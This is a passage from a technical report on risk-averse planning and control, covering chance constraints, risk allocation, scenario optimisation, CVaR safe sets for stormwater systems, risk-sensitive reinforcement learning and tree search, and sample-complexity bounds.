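A penalty sets how much a planner will give up to avoid one failure, but its main weakness is that it doesn't limit the total number of failures. In the example with two routes, a planner with a penalty of 90 always takes the risky route. If that route's failure rate rises from 4% to 4.4%, the planner still takes it every time, and failures rise by a tenth. Under a 1% limit on the probability of failure, the share of risky trips would fall from 25% to about 23% and failures would stay the same. A fixed collision table likewise doesn't limit total failures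 when traffic becomes denser, so someone has to monitor the total separately. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every climb or descend advisory they issue, and regulators collect these messages to find problems that call for a new table, a new procedure or more training.

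## Chance constraints and safe sets for continuous systems

The developers of ACAS X could put its state on a grid because a handful of quantities describe two aircraft closing on each other. Grids quickly become too large as state variables are added. A drone's position and velocity alone are six numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each has $10^{12}$ points. Planners therefore use grids for systems with two or three continuous state variables, such as positions, speeds or water levels, and look for structure that makes a grid unnecessary in larger systems.

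### A margin of so many standard deviations

The most useful structure is a linear system with Gaussian noise,

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t.$$

If the planner fixes the actions $u_t$ in advance, the state at every step is Gaussian. Its mean $m_t$ depends on the actions, but its covariance $\Sigma_t$ doesn't. For the drone, six means and a covariance matrix with 21 distinct entries describe the state distribution at each step, so the planner doesn't need the grid.

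Suppose that $h^\top x_t$, for example the distance travelled towards a wall, may exceed $b$ with probability at most $\delta$. This chance constraint is equivalent to

$$h^\top m_t+z_\delta\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma_t h}\;\le\;b,$$

where $z_\delta$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$. The mean has to stay short of the wall by a safety margin, which is 2.33 standard deviations for a limit of 1%. The planner can compute the square root beforehand, so the constraint is linear in the actions. With a linear or quadratic objective, standard solvers find the best plan even for hundreds of steps.

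### Dividing one limit among many steps

A limit usually covers the whole run, and the probability of a violation in at least one of 20 steps has no such simple formula. Boole's inequality shows that it is at most the sum of the probabilities of a violation at each step. A planner can therefore meet a total limit of 1% by allowing 0.05% at each step, which raises the margin from 2.33 to 3.29 standard deviations. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits this reformulation to Prékopa and its use in control to Ono and Williams, who in 2008 treated risk as a scarce resource to divide among the constraints, an approach they called risk allocation.

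For example, a street sweeper might drive parallel to a kerb for 20 steps, cleaning better the closer it gets. Each step adds an independent sideways error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and nobody corrects the steering. The chance of touching the kerb must not exceed 1%.

| Method | Distance from the kerb | True chance of touching it |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, 0.05% per step | 14.7 cm | below 0.1% |
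| Best split | 12.5 cm | about 0.4% |
| Exact probability for the whole run | about 11 cm | 1% |

The even split wastes most of its allowance on the early steps, when the sweeper has hardly drifted. The best split gives the last step about 0.26% and the first few steps almost nothing.

Iterative risk allocation finds a better split automatically. In the method described in *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023), the planner first solves the problem with a fixed split and checks which constraints are active, meaning that the plan runs right up to the margin. It then reduces the risk allowed for the inactive constraints, transfers the difference to the active ones, and solves again, and it repeats this until the objective stops changing. No round makes the plan worse. In an example in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), the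 true risk was far below the allocated risk under an even split, but the two nearly matched after iterative allocation.

How much performance this recovers depends on how many constraints are active. If the vehicle comes near a wall only once, at a narrow gate, the planner can allocate the whole 1% to that step, and the margin there shrinks by 29%. If two equally important limits are active and the standard deviation at one is four times that at the other, the best split reduces the total margin by only about 3% compared with an even split. Because Gaussian tails are thin, even splitting the 1% 2,000 ways requires a margin of only 4.42 standard deviations.

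The rest of the loss comes from Boole's inequality itself, which is exact when no two violations can happen in the same run. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems with a Time Varying Random Control Matrix* (2023) mistakenly states that it is exact when the constraints are independent. For independent violations the bound is slightly too high, and for the sweeper it is much too high, because a sweeper that touches the kerb at step 18 will probably still be touching it at step 19, and the sum counts that run twice.

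*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) plans for the joint probability directly. In a test with a constant-speed vehicle under random disturbances, Boole's inequality overestimated a given policy's risk, and planning with it reduced performance. With the exact method, the best policy may sometimes steer into the unsafe area after a run has broken the limit, because that run counts as a failure whether or not it stays safe afterward.

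Correcting errors during the run helps far more than choosing a clever split. If the sweeper corrects half of its current error at every step, the standard deviation never exceeds 1.16 cm, and the even split needs a margin of only 3.8 cm instead of 14.7 cm. The planner can choose such a correction rule in advance, along with the planned path, and the state stays Gaussian as long as the corrections are proportional to the error. But the corrections make the steering random too, so it needs its own chance constraint. In the covariance-steering example, the controls varied so much in the first ten steps that they might have hit their limits.

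Obstacles are harder to handle than walls because the vehicle has to pass on one side or the other, and the average of a plan that passes on the left and one that passes on the right can hit the obstacle. In 2011, Blackmore, Ono and Williams handled this by searching over the choices of side and solving a problem with ordinary margins for each choice.

### When the noise may not be Gaussian

The figure of 3.29 depends on the far tail of the noise, where engineers have the least data. A distributionally robust chance constraint must hold for every distribution in a chosen set. If the set includes all distributions with a given mean and variance, the margin becomes $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations. An intermediate choice is to assume that the density also has a single peak. The paper on random control matrices makes this assumption and applies the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin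 inequality.

| What the planner assumes | Margin at 1% | Margin at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.33 | 3.29 |
| One peak, known mean and variance | 6.59 | 29.8 |
| Known mean and variance only | 9.95 | 44.7 |

Splitting the limit over 20 steps adds little to the margin for Gaussian noise but multiplies the other two margins by about 4.5. With no assumption about the shape of the noise distribution, the sweeper would have to stay 2 metres from the kerb.

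The margin in the last row comes from a distribution that puts 1% of its probability 9.95 standard deviations from the mean and the rest at a single point just on the other side of the mean. Few physical disturbances are distributed this way. But the large margin also guarantees more than the chance constraint requires. Under every distribution with that mean and variance, the average over the worst 1% of outcomes stays within the limit, so the tightened constraint limits how severe violations can be on average as well as how likely they are.

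A third option starts from recorded data and allows for every distribution within some transport distance $\rho$ of the data's distribution, where $\rho$ is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a limit on the tail average, the margin then grows by exactly $\rho/\alpha$. With $\rho$ at 1 cm and $\alpha$ at 1%, the margin grows by 1 m, because in the worst case all the movement is concentrated in the worst 1% of outcomes. Small errors in the distribution therefore require a much larger margin when $\alpha$ is small.

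Wang and Chapman also describe a version for closed-loop policies, in which an adversary picks a disturbance distribution from the set at every step and the planner works backwards against it.

### Samples instead of a distribution

In the scenario approach, the planner draws $N$ complete disturbance sequences from a simulator or from records and looks for the best plan that meets the constraints in all of them. This requires no formula for the noise. Because each sequence covers the whole run, it doesn't require Boole's inequality either.

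The resulting plan will still fail on some new sequences. Let $V$ be the probability that it does, and let $d$ be the number of decision variables. The central theorem says that

$$P(V>\delta)\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\delta^i(1-\delta)^{N-i},$$

where the probability on the left refers to the draw of the samples. To keep this chance of an unlucky draw below $\eta$, it is enough to take

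$$N\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\delta}\Bigl(\log\frac{1}{\eta}+d\Bigr).$$

With 10 decision variables, a violation limit of 5% and $\eta$ at one in a million, this gives 953 samples. Solving the first formula directly gives about 640.

The theorem works because only a few samples determine the solution. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) defines a support scenario as a sample whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with $d$ decision variables has at most $d$ support scenarios. The remaining samples did not influence the plan, so they serve as a test that the plan has passed.

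The assumptions, as *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists them, are that:

- the samples are independent and come from the same distribution;
- the constraints are convex in the decision variables for every fixed disturbance;
- the problem has a unique solution for any set of samples.

The independence assumption fails if the samples are consecutive days from one rainy season. Having to drive around an obstacle violates the convexity assumption, and the planner then can't bound the number of influential samples before solving the problem. The samples can come from any distribution, and each can impose any number of constraints.

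The sweeper's only decision variable is the distance. At a 1% limit, the simple bound requires 2,964 recorded runs, and the planner would typically end up about 16 cm from the kerb. That is slightly worse than the even split with Gaussian noise and far better than 2 metres, but few operators have 2,964 independent runs under the same conditions. The approach also tends to produce plans that are safer than required, at the expense of performance. The violation probability is on average at most $d/(N+1)$, so the plan made from 953 samples fails about 1% of the time or less, although the limit was 5%. Planners can regain performance by discarding some of the most demanding samples, an option that *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) covers, but they then need more samples for the same guarantee.

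### Which starting states are safe

A chance-constrained plan starts from one known state, but designers often want to know which starting states make safety achievable at all, for instance how full a pond can be before a storm. Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry answered this in 2008 for general nonlinear systems with continuous states. They used the backward recursion for the probability of staying safe, replacing the sum over next states with an integral over disturbances. The recursion gives $V^*(x)$, the highest probability with which any policy can keep the state inside the safe region when starting from $x$. The safe set at level 99% consists of all states where $V^*$ is at least 0.99.

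This method gives a policy that reacts to every disturbance, and it needs neither linearity nor Gaussian noise. Its drawback is that it requires a grid, and Wang and Chapman note that it doesn't readily apply to systems without a low-dimensional model.

### How far the state leaves the safe region

In *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019) proposed safe sets that account for how severe a violation is, which the probability of a violation does not measure. Let $g(x)$ be how far state $x$ lies outside the safe region, for example the height of water above the rim, and let $G$ be the largest value of $g$ during the run. A starting state belongs to the CVaR safe set if some policy keeps the average of $G$ over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs at or below a tolerance $r$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $g$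 is 1 outside the region and 0 inside it, this reduces to the set of Abate and colleagues.

Such sets are hard to compute because $G$ is a maximum instead of a sum and CVaR has no backward recursion over the original states. In their 2019 paper, Chapman and colleagues replaced the maximum with a sum of exponentials of $g$. They then minimised the CVaR of that sum using Chow and colleagues' recursion over risk levels, which can return a value that no policy reaches. They labelled the method's correctness a conjecture, pointed to the step that lacked a proof, and cited numerical support.

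The evidence came from a retention pond with a surface of 28,292 square feet that overflows at 5 feet. Its valve could be either open or closed during a four-hour storm. The computation used 66 water levels and 9 risk levels and took about three hours. The recursion's values were mostly similar to simulated ones, but at small $\alpha$ they were up to about 20 times as high. Because the costs are exponentials, a factor of 20 corresponds to only roughly 0.3 feet of water.

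However, the example could not have exposed the flaw. The recursion goes wrong when the best action changes with the risk level, but here the best action was always to leave the valve open, because even the lightest runoff in the model exceeded what the outlet could drain. The practical finding that the pond was probably too small doesn't depend on the recursion, since simulating the open valve also gives it. Even if the pond started empty, there was at least 0.25 feet of overflow for most risk levels.

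A follow-up by Chapman in September 2019, *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, claimed to prove the recursion correct. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) drops both the claim and the recursion. It describes the recursion's derivation as an open question and says it was not known whether the recursion gives an upper or a lower bound. This is in effect a correction, though the paper doesn't present it as one. Because the recursion can make a policy look safer than it is, a set computed with it could include unsafe starting levels.

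The replacement is an upper bound that holds for every policy:

$$\text{average of } G \text{ over the worst share } \alpha\;\le\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{T}e^{\beta g(x_t)}\Bigr]\Bigr).$$

The proof combines three inequalities. First, the largest of several numbers $x$ is at most $1/\beta$ times the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials $e^{\beta x}$. Second, the tail average of a quantity's logarithm is at most the logarithm of its tail average. Third, the average of a nonnegative quantity over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes is at most its overall mean divided by $\alpha$. The result is essentially the bound behind EVaR with a single fixed $\beta$ and a sum in place of the largest exponential.

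The right-hand side contains only an expected sum, so value iteration on the original states minimises it. The level $\alpha$ just rescales the result, so one computation works for every $\alpha$. Every state that passes the test is in the true safe set, but some safe states fail it.

Chapman and colleagues tested the bound on two stormwater tanks connected by a valve, over two hours of rain. The tanks hold 3.5 and 5 feet of water. The table gives the share of safe starting levels that they identified using the bound, with $\beta$ set to 22.

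| Tolerated average overflow | α = 99% | α = 5% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ft | 74.3% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| 1 ft | 82.9% | 84.2% | 81.2% |
| 1.5 ft | 84.4% | 75.6% | 66.0% |

These are good results for a method that needs so little computation, but the comparison is with a simulation estimate of the same policy's safe set, and another policy might make more starting levels safe. The bound also has a floor. If the tanks never overflow, $g$ is 0 at all 25 time points, and the formula still gives $\log(25/\alpha)/22$, or 0.46 feet at $\alpha=0.1\%$. With this $g$, the method can't certify a smaller overflow, however dry the tanks are. A $g$ that turns negative inside the safe region removes the floor, but it also penalizes the policy for using the last part of each tank's capacity.

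*On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (Chapman, Fauß and Smith, 2021) presents an exact method, which adds the largest violation so far to the state and searches over thresholds, much as Bäuerle and Ott do for sums. The extra variable makes computation slow. For a two-tank system over 48 steps, Wang and Chapman report that optimising the CVaR of a total cost took 136 hours, compared with 10 minutes for exponential utility, both on 30 processor cores.

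Exponential utility cannot fully replace CVaR. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (2021) compared safe sets from the two measures on a stormwater system. At the most cautious setting that avoided numerical problems, the exponential utility safe set still contained noticeably more starting water levels than the CVaR safe set at $\alpha=0.5\%$.

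### Planning once or replanning

All these methods can finish their computation before the system starts. Many controllers instead use model predictive control, which solves a short planning problem at every step, applies the first action, observes the new state and solves again. Like offline planning, it relies on a given model and doesn't explore. Replanning corrects errors much as the sweeper's steering rule does, and can use a new weather forecast. But the solver has to finish within one step, so the linear and convex methods suit it better than grids.

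Recent work concentrates on this setting. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) chooses how to split the risk and how strong to make the corrections while the system runs. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the scenario approach to controllers that predict from recorded trajectories instead of a fitted model.

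When a controller replans repeatedly, the chance of a violation over the whole run can be much higher than the limit on each plan. Suppose the controller looks 20 steps ahead and allows a 0.05% chance of violation per step, so every plan respects a limit of 1%. Over 1,000 steps the allowances add up to 50%, and independent violations at that rate would give about a 39% chance of at least one. An operator who needs a 1% limit for the whole run has to divide that 1% among all 1,000 steps or track how much of it has already been used.

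A large disturbance can also leave the system in a state from which no plan meets the limit. Designers try to guarantee recursive feasibility, meaning that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. No finite margin can guarantee this for every disturbance when the noise is Gaussian, so a practical controller needs a fallback, such as the plan that violates the limit least.

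## Planning by sampling when the model is too large to enumerate

Value iteration computes a value for every state, and the linear and convex methods for continuous systems need a model of a particular form. Many models have too many states for value iteration and the wrong form for the other methods, but a program can still simulate them. A simulator takes a state and an action and draws a next state and a reward. The transition probabilities don't have to be written out, and the planner only does computation for states that its simulated runs reach.

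### Exploration without consequences

A crash in a simulator wastes only computing time, unlike a crash of the real system, so the planner can try actions of any risk while exploring. The risk measure applies only to the final policy.

A simulator also allows experiments that the real system doesn't. The planner can return to the same state a thousand times, start a run one step before a likely failure, or make storms more frequent and correct for the change afterwards.

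Some sampling methods finish planning before the system starts to act. Tree search, like model predictive control, usually plans between one real action and the next. It tries out candidate actions only in the model, and the real system carries out only the one it selects.

### Adjusting a policy on its worst runs

Suppose the policy is a neural network whose adjustable weights $\theta$ determine the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ of each action. A policy gradient method estimates how a small change in the weights would change the objective, moves the weights in the direction of improvement, and repeats. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the gradient for static CVaR:

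$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac1\alpha\,E\Bigl[\min(X-v,\,0)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr],$$

where $v$ is the VaR of the current policy. The sum is the direction that makes the actions of a run more likely. Its multiplier is negative for runs below $v$ and zero for all others, so the planner makes the actions of bad runs less likely, in proportion to how bad the runs were. The transition probabilities drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$, which is why a simulator is enough.

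In practice, the planner simulates $N$ runs, sorts them by return, sets $v$ to the return at the cutoff for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, and averages over the runs with returns below $v$. Estimating $v$ from the same runs introduces a bias that shrinks as $N$ grows. Tamar and colleagues proved that the method converges to a local optimum and used it to train a cautious Tetris player.

The 5% lottery shows how few runs contribute to the gradient estimate. Suppose the policy picks option A with probability $q=0.5$, and $\alpha$ is 10%. Of 1,000 runs, about 25 lose 100, 475 gain 10 and 500 earn 3. The worst 100 runs are the 25 losses and 75 of the runs that earn 3, so $v=3$. Only the 25 losses fall below $v$, each by 103, so only they contribute to the estimate. The derivative of $\log q$ is $1/q=2$, so the estimated derivative of the CVaR with respect to $q$ is $\tfrac{1}{100}\times25\times(-103)\times2=-51.5$.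 This exactly matches the true derivative, since the true CVaR is $3-51.5q$ for $q$ up to about 0.95.

At $\alpha=5\%$, 50 of 1,000 runs fall in the tail. If returns vary as much within the tail as outside it, an average over 50 runs has about 4.5 times the error of an average over 1,000, and the planner needs 20,000 runs to reduce the error to that of the larger average. It also needs new runs for every update, because each update changes the policy.

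### When the worst runs carry no signal

Sampling more runs doesn't always help. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and its untrained policy succeeds 20% of the time. At $\alpha=5\%$, the worst 50 of 1,000 runs all earn 0. Then $v$ is 0, every multiplier is zero, and the weights don't change, even though 200 runs reach the goal. The objective itself is flat here, because every policy that fails more than 5% of the time has a CVaR of 0.

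Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem blindness to success and proposed a two-part remedy. The planner starts with $\alpha$ at 100% and gradually lowers it to the target. In the robot example, any $\alpha$ above 80% puts some successes in the tail, which raises $v$ to 10 and gives every failure a multiplier of −10. The planner has to lower $\alpha$ more slowly than the failure rate falls, or the signal disappears again.

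The other part is to simulate hard conditions more often. If storms occur in 5% of runs, the planner can simulate them in half, so that 1,000 runs include 500 with a storm instead of 50. It then weights each storm run by 0.1 and each dry run by 1.9 to keep the averages correct. Greenberg and colleagues find suitable conditions with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the conditions that produced the worst returns. The planner must be able to set these conditions in the simulator and must know their true probabilities.

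In 2022 they reported better tail returns in maze navigation, driving and the allocation of computing resources, including cases where the ordinary CVaR gradient failed completely. Later work addressed the same problem without relying on control over the conditions. In 2024 Luo, Pan and colleagues mixed a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable one, so that the risk-neutral part produces successes that raise the tail returns. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the runs but counts any return above a cap as equal to the cap.

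Capping works because, in the threshold formula for CVaR, minimising the average shortfall below a fixed $z$ is the same as maximising the average of $\min(X,z)$. With a cap of 10, the robot's failures fall 10 short and its successes don't fall short, so there is a learning signal from the first update. The right cap is the VaR of the best policy, which isn't known in advance. If the cap is too low, the objective is flat again, and if it is too high, the planner maximises the mean.

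None of these remedies gives the policy a memory, so the network also needs the remaining distance, or the equivalent stock, as an input.

### Learning the distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos popularised in 2017, estimates the whole distribution of the future return for every state and action. A common version stores a list of quantiles. To learn the 5% quantile, the program moves its estimate up by 0.05 of a small step whenever a sampled return is above it, and down by 0.95 of a step whenever one is below. The movements balance when 5% of the samples lie below the estimate. The program can update its estimates before the run ends by using the next reward plus $\gamma$ times one of the next state's stored quantiles as a sample.

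With 200 evenly spaced quantiles, the 10% CVaR is the average of the lowest 20. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that always taking the action with the highest CVaR can end up optimising neither static nor nested CVaR.

Two earlier examples show both failures. In the two-step gamble at $\alpha=60\%$, an agent following the rule gambles regardless of the first reward, which is the same mistake the reconsidering agent makes. In the example of the machine with the warning light, at $\alpha=10\%$, suppose the operator can pay 20 to leave the machine switched off. The distribution of the return from running it has a CVaR of −10, so an operator following the rule runs it. Under nested CVaR, running it has a value of −100, so a planner using that measure pays the 20.

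The rule would make the same choices even with a perfect estimate of the distribution, so estimation error is not the cause. Lim and Malik's correction maintains a threshold during the run and updates it after each reward, much like the remaining distance.

### Tree search with the entropic risk measure

Monte Carlo tree search plans only from the current state. It builds a tree in which decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, alternate with chance nodes, where the simulator draws the next state. Each simulated run follows one path down the tree, and its return updates the records of every action on that path.

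Santos and colleagues replace the usual mean return with the ERM. At a node $h$ steps below the root, their search uses the parameter $\beta\gamma^h$, as the recursion for discounted returns requires, and tries the action with the highest

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ERM}}(s,a)+K\,\frac{N(s)^{1/4}}{N(s,a)^{1/2}}.$$

The first term is the ERM of the returns sampled after action $a$. The second is a bonus for actions with few samples, where $N(s)$ counts visits to the node and $N(s,a)$ counts the times the search chose $a$ there. After 10,000 visits, an action with 100 tries has a bonus of $K$, and one with 9,900 tries has about a tenth of that.

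Most tree searches use a logarithm instead of the fourth root. According to Santos and colleagues, Shah, Xie and Xu argued in 2020 that the original convergence proof for the logarithm assumed independence that tree search lacks. The returns recorded at a node aren't independent draws from one distribution, because the decisions below it improve during the search. The proof for the ERM version therefore starts at the last step and works upwards, showing that the estimates at each level converge once those below have converged.

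The ERM computed at the root converges to the best possible one, and the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of simulated runs. But the bound for a single decision contains the factor $e^{2\beta R}$, where $R$ is the largest absolute return. In their experiments, Santos and colleagues scaled returns to a range of width 1 and went up to $\beta=25$. With $R=1$ the factor is about $5\times10^{21}$, so the bound guarantees nothing for a search of 5,000 runs. They also fixed $K$ at 0.3, as practitioners commonly do, instead of using the value from the proof.

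The experimental results are much better than the bound. On two small problems, the search came close to the exact backward recursion in 18 of 19 settings. In the third problem, a robot had to pack groceries without crushing or spilling them. With five items, this problem has roughly 20 billion possible states. Over 500 episodes, the robot had 40 accidents at $\beta=1$ and 7 at $\beta=25$.

An alternative search that tracks the reward so far and applies the exponential only at the end had 40 and 5 accidents. The differences from the ERM search are well within the sampling error, so these experiments don't show that the ERM recursion makes packing safer. The recursion's advantages are its convergence proof and a simpler state.

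*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to objectives that depend on how often the agent visits each state. In one example, a robot should divide its time evenly among three rooms but may break down on the way into the third, so a cautious robot alternates between the two safe rooms. For such objectives, the policy generally has to depend on the history, even under the ERM.

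### Planning without knowing the state

A robot with noisy sensors knows its position only approximately. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds observations to the model, and the agent keeps a belief, which gives a probability for each state it might be in. A program usually represents the belief by particles, which are sampled states with weights. After each action, it moves every particle with the simulator and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the actual observation in its new state. The agent plans with beliefs in place of states, but there are far too many possible beliefs to list.

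*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) presents algorithms that plan for nested CVaR in this setting. The basic algorithm samples several successor beliefs for each action, values each one recursively, and averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of those values. With 4 actions, 20 successors per action and 5 steps, the last level alone has $80^5$ beliefs, about 3.3 billion.

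They therefore also adapted two existing tree searches, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, which add new branches only as a node collects more visits. Both normally estimate the value of a new node by playing randomly to the end and then update a running mean. A CVaR can't be updated from one number at a time, so the adapted versions follow each run down to the planning depth and recompute the CVaR at every node on the way back. The exploration bonus scales as $1/\sqrt\alpha$, because estimating a smaller tail takes more samples.

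The error bound for the basic algorithm worsens quickly with the number of steps. An error in the value of the next beliefs can grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$ at each step back towards the root, and for $T$ steps the bound contains

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{T-k}{\alpha^k}.$$

For 10 steps this sum is 55 at $\alpha=1$ and about 1.2 billion at $\alpha=10\%$.

Pariente and Indelman tested the tree searches at $\alpha=10\%$ in 200 episodes per planner, with 4 seconds of planning per step. In LaserTag, the agent chases a target through a grid with a noisy range sensor. In LightDark, the agent must reach a destination, and the accuracy of its position readings depends on its location. The table gives the nested value, with their costs converted to rewards.

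| Planner | LaserTag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW, risk-neutral | −15.1 | −25.7 |
| POMCPOW, nested CVaR | −12.5 | −16.7 |
| PFT-DPW, risk-neutral | −26.0 | −37.7 |
| PFT-DPW, nested CVaR | −16.3 | −18.5 |

Planning cautiously reduced the nested cost by 17% to 51%. In LaserTag, however, the choice of search algorithm mattered as much as the choice of objective, since risk-neutral POMCPOW did better than the cautious version of PFT-DPW.

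Pariente and Indelman estimated each nested value from three steps with five successors per step, so the worst 10% at each step is just the worst of five samples. On average, that is milder than the true 10% tail. For costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst of five averages 0.83, while the true 10% tail averages 0.95. They also didn't measure static CVaR, so an operator can't tell from the table how bad the worst tenth of episodes was.

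In Pariente and Indelman's later paper, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), the planner maximises an expected total, but the reward of each step is now its CVaR over the states in the current belief. Suppose a robot believes with probability 5% that it is at the top of a staircase, where driving forward would give a reward of −100, and 0 anywhere else. The expected reward is −5, but the 10% CVaR is −50.

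Any existing POMDP planner can use this objective after a change to its reward calculation. Repeated CVaRs no longer magnify the sampling error, and its factor for 10 steps is 55 for any $\alpha$. The error from representing the belief by particles still has a factor of $1/\alpha$, but that factor doesn't compound over steps.

However, the planner is risk-averse only about the system's current state. If the sensors are perfect, the belief contains a single state, so the CVaR equals the ordinary reward and the planner is risk-neutral about future events. This objective therefore suits a robot that is likely to be unsure of its location better than one whose main risk is a rare event such as a storm.

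### How many samples caution requires

Sample complexity is the number of simulator calls that guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability. For static risk measures, *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* gives an upper bound that, apart from constants and logarithms, is

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,T^4L^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $T$ is the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss. $L$ is the steepest slope of the function that the measure applies to the total cost. It is 1 for the mean and $1/\alpha$ for the threshold formula for CVaR, so the CVaR bound grows as $1/\alpha^2$. With 10 states, 3 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the bound is about 4.8 million samples for the mean and 1.9 billion for the 5% CVaR.

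Halving $\alpha$ quadruples this bound, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by 16. The true requirement may grow more slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks, since counting the runs in the tail would suggest growth proportional to $1/\alpha$. Tracking the reward so far adds only a logarithmic factor, because the planner computes that total itself and has nothing more to learn from the simulator.

The bound also does not depend on the number of states and actions if the same random disturbance drives the system in every state. In a stormwater network, for example, a planner can use one sampled hour of rain to compute what would happen at every combination of water levels and valve settings. The bound then grows as $T^5L^2/\varepsilon^2$ times the number of continuous variables.

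For the nested ERM, exponential growth is unavoidable. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study discounted problems with rewards between 0 and 1, where the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. To estimate the best values within $\varepsilon$, they prove that a number of samples of the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\beta^2}\,e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$$

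is enough. The best earlier bound had twice the exponent. Mortensen and Talebi had already proved that no method can avoid the factor $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$ in every such problem, so only a factor of about the squared horizon still separates the two results. For finding a good policy, the upper bound is larger by another factor, which is at most the squared horizon.

With $\gamma=0.95$, the exponential factor is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.5$ and 485 million at $\beta=1$. Doubling either $\beta$ or the horizon squares the factor. The risk-neutral requirement grows only with the cube of the horizon.

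A one-step example shows why the number of samples can grow exponentially. Suppose the next state is normally worth 20, but with probability $p$ it is worth nothing. At $\beta=1$, the ERM is 20 if $p$ is zero and about 19.3 if $p$ is 1 in 485 million. To estimate the ERM to within 0.3, a planner must distinguish these two cases, and it typically needs hundreds of millions of samples to see the bad state even once. This comes from the exponential weight on bad outcomes rather than from nesting, since the example has only one step. Mild caution requires far fewer samples, because the exponential factor is only 2.7 when $\beta$ times the range of returns is 1.

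| Objective | Growth with caution and horizon | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $T^4$ | optimal |
| Static CVaR | $T^4/\alpha^2$ | upper bound |
| Nested CVaR in a POMDP | $(1/\alpha)^{2T-1}$ successors per node | upper bound |
| Nested ERM | $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$, times powers of the horizon | exponential part unavoidable |

The entry for nested CVaR follows from Pariente and Indelman's error bound and is $10^{19}$ successors per node at $\alpha=10\%$ and 10 steps. Their planners nonetheless improved on the risk-neutral ones with 4 seconds of computation per step. The general bounds for static CVaR and nested ERM are proportional to the number of states, so for the grocery robot they would include a factor of 20 billion. Tree search avoids that factor because it samples only what can follow from the current state, but its tree grows exponentially with the number of steps.

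## Planning when the model's probabilities are uncertain

The methods so far assume the model's probabilities are correct, but in practice someone has to estimate them from records. The estimation errors make the chosen policy look better than it is. A planner picks the policy with the highest estimated return, and an estimate can be high because the policy is good or because the errors favour it.

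*Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with two actions whose random rewards both have a true mean of 0. The planner averages some samples of each and picks the action with the higher average. Each average is unbiased, but the higher one overestimates the true mean on average, by 0.56 if each has a standard error of 1. With ten such actions, the overestimate is 1.54 on average.

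The same thing happens in the 5% lottery, where option A pays 10 or loses 100 and option B pays a certain 3. Suppose the planner estimates the chance of a loss from 20 past plays of A. A has the higher estimated mean if that estimate is below 6.4%, so the planner picks A if the record shows at most one loss. The planner therefore picks A 74% of the time, and in those cases A's estimated mean averages 7.2, although its true mean is 4.5. In 36% of all cases the record shows no losses. A is then worth 10 under every risk measure in this report, so a planner who maximises CVaR on the estimated model is no safer than one who maximises the mean.

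Mannor and colleagues suggest using one half of the data to choose the policy and the other half to evaluate it. This removes the bias from the estimate but doesn't improve the policy, and they doubt that any general procedure could, because the data lack the information.

The errors can be large even with a lot of data. Mannor and colleagues divided the records of 1.72 million customers of a clothing catalogue into 250 groups, with about 657,000 observations in each. From each group they estimated a model with 64 states and computed the average value of a customer under the company's existing mailing policy. The estimate from the full data was $28.54, but the 95% interval for the estimates from single groups ran from $26.59 to $30.49.

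### The worst plausible model

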